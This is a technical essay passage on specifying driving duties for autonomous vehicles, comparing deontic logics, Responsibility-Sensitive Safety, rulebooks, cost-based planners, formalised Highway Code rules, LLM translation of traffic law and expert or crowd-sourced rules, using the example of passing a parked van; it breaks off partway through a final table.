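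The problem is in step 1, because the operator dstit applies only when the ego's action makes the collision certain, whatever the other drivers do. In the braking example it doesn't apply, because the driver of the third car may be paying attention and stop in time. Suppose repeated braking raises the probability of a collision from 1% to 30%, and a collision then happens. Most people would say that the ego contributed to it, but [ego dstit: φ] is false, and so is formula 3. The derivation therefore doesn't cover the everyday cases that motivate it.

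Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this difficulty by assuming an accident that the ego can facilitate and interpreting the formula under that assumption. A probabilistic logic such as EAU would suit the concern better, because an engineer could require the ego to keep the probability of a collision between others below some limit. Repeated braking could violate that requirement.

Step 4 is also doubtful. The two remarks that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite from the RSS paper explain why the limits for different cars never contradict each other and why a computer can calculate them quickly. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Neither remark is a claim that accidents between others are acceptable. Such an accident also requires someone to have broken the rules, since no collisions happen if everybody complies.

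Still, the worry has some basis, and the RSS paper contains a better example. A car drives too fast towards a stationary one and swerves around it at the last moment. The car behind it sees the stationary car too late and crashes. The swerving car broke its duty towards the stationary car but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is not clear whether one can blame it. RSS prohibits what this car did, but its definition of responsibility doesn't settle who is responsible for the crash.

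### How a program checks for a duty

The algorithm outlined earlier determines whether a car, modelled as a weighted automaton, has a given duty, but not whether the car will fulfil it.

The program finds the best and worst values an action can lead to by building a copy of the automaton in which that action is the only first move and all later moves remain open. If the value of a history is its shortest time to collision, the program only has to examine each loop in the automaton and the routes leading to it, because every endless drive in a finite automaton eventually repeats itself. For discounted sums, it uses value iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes, and reverses the signs of the weights to find the worst value.

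The program discards every action whose best value is below another action's worst, then tests the rest with the model checker nuXmv. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula, which means that long obligations add more computing time than detailed models do. For conditional obligations, the program must first trace the drives that meet the condition, and the condition must be one that is settled within a fixed number of steps.

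As the example of the two following distances showed, comparing ranges can miss a duty when other drivers have choices of their own. In a pass, this can matter for the return. Suppose the ego is in the oncoming lane and can return now or a second later:

| | Oncoming driver keeps going | Oncoming driver slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Ego returns at once | 5 | 10 |
| Ego returns a second later | 4 | 9 |

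Returning at once is better in both columns, so the ego vehicle has a duty to do it. But the two actions' ranges, 5 to 10 and 4 to 9, overlap, so the program keeps both actions and does not report the duty.

The appendix to the 2020 paper includes a lemma that comparing the ranges is equivalent to checking for dominance, but this holds in only one direction. If the ranges do not overlap, one action dominates the other, but an action can also dominate when the ranges overlap, as here.

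The program may keep actions that are not optimal, but it never discards an optimal one. Any duty it reports is therefore real, because every optimal action guarantees the formula. However, it may miss a duty, and since a permission in DAU is the absence of a contrary duty, it may also report a permission that does not exist. In the example, the program would report that the ego is permitted to stay out for another second in front of an oncoming car.

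### The motorway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the program on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for joining and leaving a motorway. If every car uses this controller, no cars collide, and each either completes its manoeuvre or safely gives up. In the first model, however, other cars need not use it, and one of them can hit the ego from any state except the one in which the ego has given up joining.

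The model passed three basic checks. The ego can get onto the motorway, it can reach the exit within four steps, and there is at least one future without a collision. These checks concern what is possible and involve no duties.

They then checked the duty to avoid a collision at the next step, ⊙[ego cstit: X¬collision]. Like the conditional duty never to collide, it fails wherever another car can hit the ego, because no action there guarantees safety even for one step. On a two-lane road, even an ego waiting behind a tractor would have no duty to avoid a collision if the model let an oncoming driver swerve across the line at any moment.

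The proper response in RSS suggests a more useful duty. It limits only the ego's own actions, such as how hard it brakes and whether it moves sideways, so the ego can guarantee compliance whatever other drivers do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did not check such a duty. They instead treated avoiding collisions as a task for the group and changed the model.

In the modified model, a second car normally avoids the ego. A collision happens only if the ego refuses to yield while merging and the other driver is aggressive. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this model with two sets of weights, one that strongly favours yielding and one that makes not yielding optimal. They also checked the permission not to wait for the right of way and a more aggressive permission to make sure of not waiting. The results at the merging state were:

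| | First model | Modified, yielding favoured | Modified, not yielding favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| Permission not to wait | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permission to make sure of not waiting | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for the permission not to wait in the first model is misleading, because the ego cannot use that permission. The ego waits for the right of way in every possible drive from the merging state, so it never *deliberately* waits, and the formula is trivially true.

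The last two columns describe the same cars with the same possible movements, and only the weights differ. When yielding is the only optimal action, it guarantees no collision at the next step, so avoiding one is a duty. If the designer makes refusing to yield optimal, that guarantee is lost and the duty no longer holds, even though a collision is just as possible and harmful as before.

Favouring caution also has a drawback. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine that the ego is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the motorway early. In the first model, it may do so whenever the exit is within reach. In the modified model, considerate cruising is the only optimal action after a considerate merge. This keeps the ego on the motorway for at least one more step, so the ambulance may not exit immediately even when it could.

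## Can written driving rules be ranked by preference?

When a parked van blocks its lane, the ego vehicle must either cross the centre line or stand still until the van leaves. For such cases, several methods keep the written rules and add a preference that determines which rule the vehicle breaks.

### Constraints and costs

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) distinguishes two ways of putting a rule into the program that computes a car's path. The rule can be a constraint, which excludes every path that breaks it, or a cost, which adds a penalty to those paths before the program chooses the one with the lowest total cost. The paper likens constraints to deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it respects duties, and costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results.

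Their basic cost function contains no traffic rules yet:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|.

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at time step i, and δ is the steering angle. If the designer raises the weight C₂, the car steers more gently but strays further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton then simulated a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle in the car's lane. When both lane boundaries were constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind. When crossing the centre line carried only a small penalty, as it might in a passing zone, the car passed the obstacle on the left. A separate constraint against collisions allows this only if there is no oncoming traffic. Where the view ahead is too short, the designer can keep the penalty for crossing the centre line high and let the car use the shoulder instead.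 *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* reports experiments with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

Numerical penalties set the rate at which one undesirable outcome can be traded for another. Suppose that crossing the centre line has a penalty of 100 and each second of standing still has a penalty of 1. The ego vehicle then crosses the line to pass the van if it would otherwise have to wait more than 100 s. If a constraint forbids crossing the line, the ego vehicle stays behind the van however long the wait.

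Gerdes and Thornton recommend treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic law as a cost. A designer could instead give collisions a cost a million times higher than the others, but such extreme weights can make the computation unstable and the steering abrupt. Gerdes and Thornton prefer a cost for traffic law because people already treat the law that way, for example when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle.

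Constraints can also conflict, as when an obstacle appears too close to stop for and the only way round it crosses a double yellow line. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which enforces the constraint as long as some path satisfies it and otherwise replaces it with a very high penalty. A slack variable doesn't get the ego past the parked van, because the ego can satisfy every constraint by stopping. The ego will pass the van only if the penalty for crossing the centre line is low enough for the penalty for a long wait to exceed it.

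*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, contains the stricter view that an automated car should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing is coming. By that standard, an ego behind a double-parked van has to wait, since it can avoid a collision by standing still.

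### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presented a method that replaces most exchange rates with an order of priority. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car parts supplier Aptiv.

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives each trajectory x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which measures how badly x breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. A trajectory includes the movements of everyone on the road. Censi and colleagues exclude no trajectory as infeasible, so the car can look for the least bad option even when all of them are terrible. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning.

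How a designer measures violations of a rule matters as much as the rule itself. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the designer could assign a violation score of 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit, but slowing down afterward would then not lower the score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car exceeds the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed.

The same applies to a rule against driving in the opposite lane. If the rule counts the seconds spent in that lane, an ego that has pulled out has a reason to return as soon as possible, without a separate contrary-to-duty rule. If the rule records only whether the ego entered the lane, the ego no longer has this reason, as the duty to return disappeared in DAU when every history of passing had the value 0.

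The priority order then ranks the trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less badly. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares trajectories as in alphabetical order, starting with the highest rule and moving to the next only when there is an exact tie.

A designer may also leave two rules unranked. In an example by Censi and colleagues, the car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

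- a: it stays in its lane and the obstacle blocks it.
- b: it squeezes past inside its lane, closer to the obstacle than the clearance rule allows.
- c: it crosses the lane boundary and keeps its distance.
- d: it does the same by a longer route.

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Clearance and lane keeping rank between them, in no set order. Trajectory a is therefore the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b is incomparable with c and d, so the rulebook allows the planner to choose b or c. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c is best, and if the order is reversed, b is best. Censi and colleagues tested both orders in the planner of a nuTonomy research car, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed inside the lane when lane keeping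 ranked higher.

### Three rules and a parked van

An autonomous vehicle might have three rules: avoid collisions, keep out of the opposite lane, and make progress. In one scenario, the van's driver will be back in ten minutes, an oncoming car is close, and passing the van takes 6 s in the opposite lane.

| Trajectory | Collision | Time in opposite lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 s | 600 s |
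| Let the oncoming car go by, then pass | 0 | 6 s | 15 s |
| Pass at once and hit the oncoming car | Above 0 | 3 s | Any |

If the collision rule ranks highest, the crash ranks last regardless of the order of the other two rules. If the lane rule ranks above progress, waiting is best because it puts the ego in the opposite lane for 0 s rather than 6 s, and the planner never compares the delays. It would still choose waiting if the driver had abandoned the van, so the ego would wait forever.

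If progress ranks above the lane rule, the ego passes as soon as it can do so with a collision measure of zero. That solves the problem of the van but creates another when the traffic ahead is moving. An ego behind a car moving at 18 m/s would spend 25 s in the opposite lane to arrive one second earlier.

If the two rules are left unranked, waiting and passing are both acceptable, so the car still has to choose between them. Censi and colleagues also allow a designer to give two rules the same rank and combine them into a weighted sum. If the sum is time in the opposite lane plus c times the delay, the ego passes the van when 6 + 15c is less than 600c, or when c is above about 0.01. They used such a sum in a test near an intersection, where the car had to balance a late lane change against a sharp turn, and the planned path changed with the weight. The sum reintroduces an exchange rate, but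 only between those two rules.

The designer can also split the progress rule, putting "delay beyond 60 s" above the lane rule and leaving the full delay below it. The ten-minute wait then has an excess delay of 540 s, so the ego passes. If the driver of the van will be back in 30 s, neither option has any excess delay, so the choice depends on the lane rule and the ego waits. This requires the ego to predict how long the van will stay, which is hard unless someone is sitting in it.

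### When every risk of collision counts

The ego can only estimate the probability that a trajectory ends in a crash, but the table treats the outcome as certain. Suppose the designer uses that probability as the collision measure, and it is one in ten million for waiting and two in ten million for passing on a straight, empty road. Waiting then ranks above passing, however long the delay.

Strict priority therefore forbids almost every pass. Oddly, though, the ego would have to pass if it estimated that standing in the lane was even slightly riskier than passing, because somebody might run into it from behind. The lower rules, on lanes and progress, matter only when the two risk estimates are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens.

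A threshold can let the other rules affect the choice. Censi and colleagues measure clearance as max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the smallest sideways distance to the obstacle and C₀ is the distance required, so any distance above C₀ counts as full compliance. The collision rule could likewise use max(0, p − p₀). If p₀ is one in a million, both options for the van measure zero and the other rules determine the choice. As with a limit on collision probability under EAU, the threshold applies regardless of how much time passing saves. The ego may pass at 0.9 in a million to save a second but not at 1.1 in a million to save an hour.

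Rulebooks can also distinguish between collisions. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the ego at 1 m/s. The ego was driving at 9.5 m/s and could brake at up to 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the ego's fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

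This kind of ranking captures the idea of blame in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but not the safe distances or the proper responses, which a designer could add as further rules. Censi and colleagues go too far in believing that the ranking fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Rulebooks compared with human preferences

The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing driving software based on the idea of priority groups.

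Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules, each with a measure of violation. For driving on the correct side of the road, the measure adds up the area of the car on the wrong side at each time step, so it counts both the distance over the line and the time spent there. Because 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, they sort the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and passenger comfort, and let users reorder whole groups.

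Their baseline order puts safety-critical rules first, road compliance second, and progress and comfort last. An ego vehicle with this order would wait forever behind the van. For an ambulance on duty, they suggest moving progress above road compliance so that it may drive against traffic. They also mention a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

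To check the baseline, Chang and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of possible trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the overall human preference for 80.9% of the pairs. Machine-learning models trained on the dataset reached 79.1% and 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so the rulebook had little room to do better.

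Agreement rose to 86% when a program chose a separate order of groups for each scenario. Trying every possible order gave the same maximum, so this figure seems to measure how well the orders can fit the preferences rather than how well they would predict new ones. In one scenario where pedestrians came very close to the car, most people preferred the car to hold its course, but the baseline ranked swerving to keep a distance higher.

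The comparison left out the progress and comfort rules because of dataset limitations. Chang and colleagues argue that adding them would not reduce agreement, because they rank lowest. But whether to wait or pass depends mainly on how progress ranks against the lane rule, which the 80.9% agreement does not test.

The wording of a rule also affected the results. The original rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the whole car, so a car that edges half a metre over the line to pass a van breaks it. Chang and colleagues changed the rule to apply only to the car's centre, so that the same car would not break it. With this change, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs, the deciding rule changed for 171, and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%.

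The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, chosen to represent several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. To score a drive, Chang and colleagues give each rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the broken rules. The three rules in the van example have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those below it, so violations of lower-ranked rules can never outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. But the score does not reflect how badly the car broke a rule, so half a second in the opposite lane counts as much as a minute.

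They tested two driving programs in a simulator, a simple rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 runs per scenario. The average scores below range from 0 (the car broke no rules) to 1 (it broke all of them).

| Scenarios | Planner: runs with a violation | Planner: average score | Learned policy: runs with a violation | Learned policy: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
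| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The high percentages count runs that break any rule, however minor, so they are less alarming than they look and less informative than the scores. In the near-accidents, the planner broke rules in only slightly more runs than the learned policy, but its average score was about twice as high. The manoeuvres listed for the common scenarios include lane changes but not overtaking, so the benchmark would need new scenarios to test passing on a two-lane road.

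### Breaking the rules as little as possible

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach penalty points to explicit norms and have the agent choose the plan with the fewest points when it can't reach its goal lawfully. An earlier version of their system had a "risky" mode that looked only for the shortest plan. It treated two plans with the same route as equally good even if one involved driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. With penalties, the speeding carries 3 points, as does entering a road marked "Do not enter". Failing to stop for pedestrians who are crossing also carries 3 points at first, but Tummala and Inclezan go on to refine that penalty. They use the three-point scale only as an illustration.

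In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) do not use fixed priorities, because they want the compromise to depend on the situation. They mention press reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin, and argue that a planner that treats every rule as a constraint may freeze when the rules conflict.

Their rules are in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. Each formula yields a robustness score, which is negative if the drive breaks the rule. For "always stay at least 2 m from the cyclist", the score is the smallest distance minus 2 m. Wu and Lyu divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and proceed in two stages:

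1. The planner gives each negotiable rule an allowance δ, so that its robustness score may fall as low as −δ. It then finds the smallest total of these allowances that makes some trajectory possible.
2. It looks for trajectories that reduce the risk to each road user, while keeping the total allowance within a fixed margin of that minimum. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and by the vulnerability of the road user, which is about 0.91 for a pedestrian and 0.30 for an ambulance.

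The second stage keeps only Pareto-optimal trajectories, for which no alternative reduces one risk without increasing another. To find them, the planner minimises the risk to one road user while capping the risks to the others. It repeats this with many different caps, then discards any result if another has a lower risk for at least one road user and no higher risk for the rest.

Wu and Lyu tested the method in two simulated cases. In one, an ambulance approaches the ego from behind at an intersection and a pedestrian steps into the road. The chosen trajectory was a gradual left turn with smooth braking. In the other, the ego is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control car approaches from behind. With the first stage alone, the ego moved only slightly into the emergency lane, because that broke the rules least. With the second stage, the ego accelerated and moved further into that lane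 to reduce the risk of being hit, even though this broke the lane rule more than necessary.

This second case is a good argument against minimising violations alone, since the option with the smallest violation was not the safest. But two simulated cases are thin evidence, and neither involves overtaking. The planner's horizon was also only 2 s, while a pass can take 10 s or more.

Adding up the allowances also implicitly sets a trade-off between the rules, which depends on the units the designer chooses. Suppose that passing the van takes the ego 1.5 m over the centre line, while waiting leaves it 10 m short of its goal. If both are measured in metres, passing needs a total allowance of 1.5 and waiting needs 10, so the ego passes. If the designer measured progress in units of 10 m, waiting would need an allowance of only 1, and the ego would wait.

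The trajectories on the final list are not all equally acceptable. One may protect the pedestrian but put the ego vehicle's passengers at greater risk, and another may do the reverse. Wu and Lyu pick the one closest to what a standard controller would do, without judging whose risk matters more. In both of their cases, the only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area, so even the distance to a pedestrian is negotiable.

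### Obligations as the best way to satisfy explicit goals

Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, separate rules from preferences more completely. They write if-then rules as ordinary logical formulas, called goals, which must all be true, and they keep the preferences outside the logic. If p is obligatory but people can violate it, the goal becomes "p or s", where s is what happens otherwise, and a separate preference ranks outcomes with p above outcomes with s. For example, a ban on keeping library books too long becomes "if a book is overdue and you have it, you are liable to a fine". This resembles Anderson and Kanger's method, except that each rule has its own alternative instead of a general "violation".

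A program receives the facts, the goals, the available actions and the preferences. It searches for actions that make every goal true and lead to an outcome that no other choice improves on. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best outcomes.

For the van, the goal might be

van-ahead → (wait-up-to-60-s ∨ pass-and-return ∨ turn-back),

with the alternatives in order of preference. If the van leaves after 30 s, the ego ought to wait. If the van stays and the opposite lane is clear, the ego ought to pass and return, and if the lane never clears, it ought to turn back. An engineer can change the order of preference without rewriting the goal.

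The method also handles the puzzle about accelerating. The goals are enter → accelerate and ¬enter → ¬accelerate, and outcomes in which the ego vehicle stays out of the opposite lane are better. In the best outcome, it neither enters nor accelerates. Once it has entered, it can satisfy the goals only by accelerating, so it ought to accelerate, and there is no contradiction.

If the ego vehicle's motor fails after it has pulled out to pass, no outcome satisfies the goals. There are then no best outcomes, so by the definition everything is obligatory. To avoid this, the designer has to add another alternative in advance, such as stopping on the verge. A rulebook doesn't have this problem, because it can always rank the remaining trajectories by how badly they break the rules.

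The definition also makes facts obligatory. The van is parked in every best outcome, so it ought to be parked, much as an ego in DAU could have an irrelevant duty about its motor. Kowalski and Satoh think there is too much emphasis in deontic logic on what follows from obligations and too little on satisfying goals. A planner that only chooses actions would never use the conclusion about the van. But the designer has to make sure that the program can't also choose other people's actions. Otherwise, the best outcome might be one in which an oncoming driver stops.

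Keeping preferences separate also lets a program find a set of actions that satisfies the goals, keep searching for better ones, and act on the best it has found when time runs out. This suits a car that has only a second or two to decide.

### Rivals or parts of one specification?

A car that has to pass other vehicles needs rules to define what counts as a violation and preferences to determine which violation is worse.

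An engineer shouldn't use a ranking of rules in place of an exception to a rule. British law, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a parked van but not to pass a car moving at 25 mph. If the engineer leaves out this exception and ranks progress above the line rule, the ego passes the van but also passes the car illegally. If the engineer instead writes the exception into the line rule, that rule can rank above progress, and the ego passes the van and stays behind the car.

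A rulebook can supply the ranking that DAU needs. If it puts avoiding collisions first, the lane rule second and progress third, waiting ranks above a safe pass and a safe pass ranks above a crash. This is the order in the 2020 example, so it yields the same duty not to pass. If progress instead ranks above the lane rule, a safe pass ranks above waiting, and DAU yields no duty to pass or not to pass, as in the earlier example of a risky but worthwhile pass.

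Shea-Blymyer and Abbas contrast building in rules with deriving duties from preferences, but here the preferences come from the rules, and the duties follow from the preferences. The two approaches compete only where a designer makes a rule an absolute constraint. If the rule against crossing the centre line is absolute, the ego vehicle cannot pass the van, however strong the preference for passing.

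## Who decides the rules and preferences?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a rule such as "oncoming traffic implies change lanes" "must be built in by a human designer". But the derivation they prefer also depends on human choices. In their passing example, they chose the values, the ego vehicle's actions and the futures that each action leaves open.

Elsewhere in the 2020 paper they work backwards. They take two duties from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that the car is meant to have, and infer what the tree and the value function must look like for the car to have them. A value function chosen in this way is just another means of writing down duties that people have already settled on. (The inferred tree also has a flaw. Its optimal action includes a history on which the ego breaks the right-of-way rule. By the paper's own definition of "ought", the duty to keep that rule then fails.)

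The objection is stronger if it is about how much people have to anticipate rather than whether they are involved at all. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that their logic produces new duties uniformly as the situation changes, whereas a designer has to add explicit rules case by case.

### One ranking, three obstacles

Suppose a designer subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 10 points for each second in the opposite lane. Passing a stationary obstacle takes 6 s, and the opposite lane is certain to stay clear. Two numbers then settle what the ego ought to do in situations the designer never listed:

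| Obstacle | Value of waiting | Value of passing | Derived duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen branch, cleared after 30 minutes | −1,800 | −60 | Pass |
| City bus at a stop for 20 s | −20 | −60 | Wait |
| School bus letting children off for 90 s | −90 | −60 | Pass |

The first two duties are sensible and show the main advantage of preferences over rules. Following the third would be illegal in the United States, where drivers on a two-lane road must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. An engineer who writes rules could forget school buses just as easily. But a missing rule may leave a visible gap, while the ranking produces a definite duty that looks as well founded as the other two.

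The logic can also help the designer find such mistakes. A model checker can show that these weights imply a duty to pass the school bus. The designer can then change the weights to alter the duties, as happened with the motorway controller. This works only if the model includes school buses and somebody checks for that duty.

Explicit rules allow a similar check. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, propose running formalised rules side by side in a model checker to find conflicts. Their example is the rule to stop at a red light, which conflicts with the green arrow that lets drivers turn on red.

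The 2020 objection shows that rules written one at a time leave gaps and that a ranking can fill them, but a human designer still determines what fills them. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, point out that nobody makes decisions inside an automated car while it drives, so people have to settle its general rules of behaviour when they build it. The same is true of its preferences. Designers can take both from the law, experts or the public.

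### The Highway Code as a program

For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, researchers went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand. They first had to decide which rules apply to a driverless car, and left out, for example, the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. They also noticed that Rule 113 allows a car to drive at night without headlights where there is street lighting, which would worry other road users.

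They wrote each rule they kept as one or more Prolog facts. They labelled the required actions "must" where the Code states a legal requirement and "should" where it gives advice. Rule 166 of the Code tells drivers not to overtake where they cannot see far enough ahead, such as before a bend, but it does not use the capitalised "MUST NOT" that marks a legal requirement. An engineer therefore faces a difficult choice about whether the ego vehicle may weigh this rule against a long delay.

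The researchers also found an implicit hierarchy in the Code. A police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Their program doesn't explicitly encode this hierarchy or check whether its recommendations conflict, so the car's own software has to make the final decision.

Sartor and colleagues wrote the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into Prolog, so that people and cars could use the same text. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Sartor and Wyner, describes a later system. Its version of Rule 170 requires a vehicle at a junction to give way to any pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. The Code limits this to pedestrians crossing a road that the driver is turning into or out of, so the translation has lost a condition.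 A lawyer who knows no Prolog could find that mistake by comparing the two texts.

Sartor and Wyner also let a car break a rule if it has a "justification", such as rushing a patient to hospital. As printed, their code accepts any justification, so being late for a meeting would also exempt the car from stopping at a stop sign. A separate program, acting like a police officer or judge, decides afterwards whether to impose a penalty.

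Each car starts with a number of points and loses some when it breaks a rule. If it has T points and the penalty is P, its willingness to break rules falls from B to

B − (P/T) × B = B × (T − P)/T.

Willingness stays proportional to the points a car has left. If a car with 12 points and a willingness of 0.4 receives a 3-point penalty, its willingness drops to 0.3. People have to choose the penalties, the starting number of points and the initial willingness.

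In this system, a car follows the safety rules when it detects another road user it might hit, and is more flexible when it detects nobody. This would be dangerous when passing, because a blind bend can hide an oncoming car from it. Sartor and Wyner call the mechanism a proof of concept and apply it to junctions, not to overtaking.

The law also leaves out numbers that the car needs. Alves and Schwammberger formalise two junction rules but do not specify the size of a safe gap, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. They also expect the priority between conflicting rules to depend on the situation.

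### How accurately do language models translate traffic law?

Language models can do some of this work. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that used models including GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

In a 2026 test by Zin and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with a staged prompt correctly formalised 15 of 20 German rules, including four of the six that mention overtaking. One of the two overtaking rules it got wrong concerns a lane so narrow that a driver cannot overtake without crossing the solid line. The rule forbids the driver even to start overtaking, but none of the three methods tested captured the link between the narrow lane and the prohibition.

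The staged prompt's advantage over ordinary worked examples could be due to chance. The two methods differed on only five rules, and the staged prompt was right on four of them.

The model also produced predicates such as "safe distance" without defining the distance in metres. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end, and its output did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. So engineers still have to supply thresholds, time limits and priorities, and much of the disagreement about passing is about these.

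In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find the duties that apply in a particular scene. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and tagged each with the conditions under which it applies, such as a type of road or marking. Their program retrieves a provision only if the scene matches all of its tags. The language model, Qwen3-8B, then lists in plain words what the car must and must not do.

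They tested this on 896 combinations of scene features. The scores below measure how far the words in the model's answer overlap with those in an answer written by people, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same words):

| Method | What the car must do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Best other method tested | 0.364 | 0.390 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.733 | 0.772 |

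The new method roughly doubles the best previous score, but the score measures word overlap, which is weak evidence of legal accuracy. "Do not overtake when the vehicle ahead is turning left" and the same sentence with "right" share nine of their ten words, so the wrong version would score 0.9. The method also produces text, which someone would still have to formalise before a model checker could use it.

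### Asking experts: SLEEC rules

Some norms of good driving are not in the traffic code. For example, the law may allow the ego to follow a cyclist at a distance that the cyclist finds threatening. Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules to capture such norms.

A SLEEC rule has a default and a list of exceptions, in the form "when this happens, do that, unless …, in which case …". If several exceptions apply, the last one in the list wins. A rule for passing might be:

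- When the ego catches up with another vehicle, it stays behind,
- unless that vehicle is stationary and the opposite lane is clear, in which case the ego passes,
- unless that vehicle is a school bus with flashing red lights, in which case the ego waits.

If the engineer swapped the two exceptions, the ego vehicle would pass the school bus whenever the opposite lane was clear. The order of the exceptions determines which one prevails, as the superiority relation does in defeasible logic, so the people who write the list also decide the priorities.

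De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, followed this method for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They first identified the relevant ethical principles, such as dignity, autonomy and avoiding harm. They then looked at where the robot's abilities could raise concerns, drafted rules, and revised them among themselves and with outside experts, ending with nine rules.

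One rule covers what the robot does when a patient is not exercising. By default, it shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks how the patient feels, and if the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The team linked each step to the principles behind it, so a critic can dispute a principle, its application or the order of the exceptions. A specification for passing could record its reasons in the same way, but DAU does not.

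De Sanctis and colleagues' version also allows a deadline with a fallback, such as "return within 12 s, otherwise call the safety supervisor". The fallback is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and experts can write it without knowing deontic logic.

Expert agreement is a limited source of rules, because a different group of experts might order the exceptions differently. SLEEC rules also govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe medical problems to the robot's main program. If engineers divided the work in a car the same way, the SLEEC rules would cover consideration for the cyclist, but someone else would have to decide how much risk of a head-on collision is acceptable.

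### Asking the public

Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook against human preferences that Helou and colleagues collected for *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). Helou and colleagues also scored each trajectory by how badly it broke each of 14 driving rules written by specialists.

They then compared a rulebook, written without reference to the preferences, with models trained on those preferences. The 14 rules were enough to predict most of the preferences, and the rulebook was not much less accurate than the trained models. The disagreements pointed to possible improvements in the rulebook and to missing rules.

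Such data can correct a designer's assumptions, but specialists chose the scenarios, the trajectories and the rules, so the public judged only the options it was given. Comparing trajectories is also a poor way to find out what risk people accept, because a pass that goes well looks the same whether the chance of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a million.

Majority preferences may not even form a ranking. Suppose three people compare waiting, passing now and passing after the next bend:

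| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wait | Pass later | Pass now |
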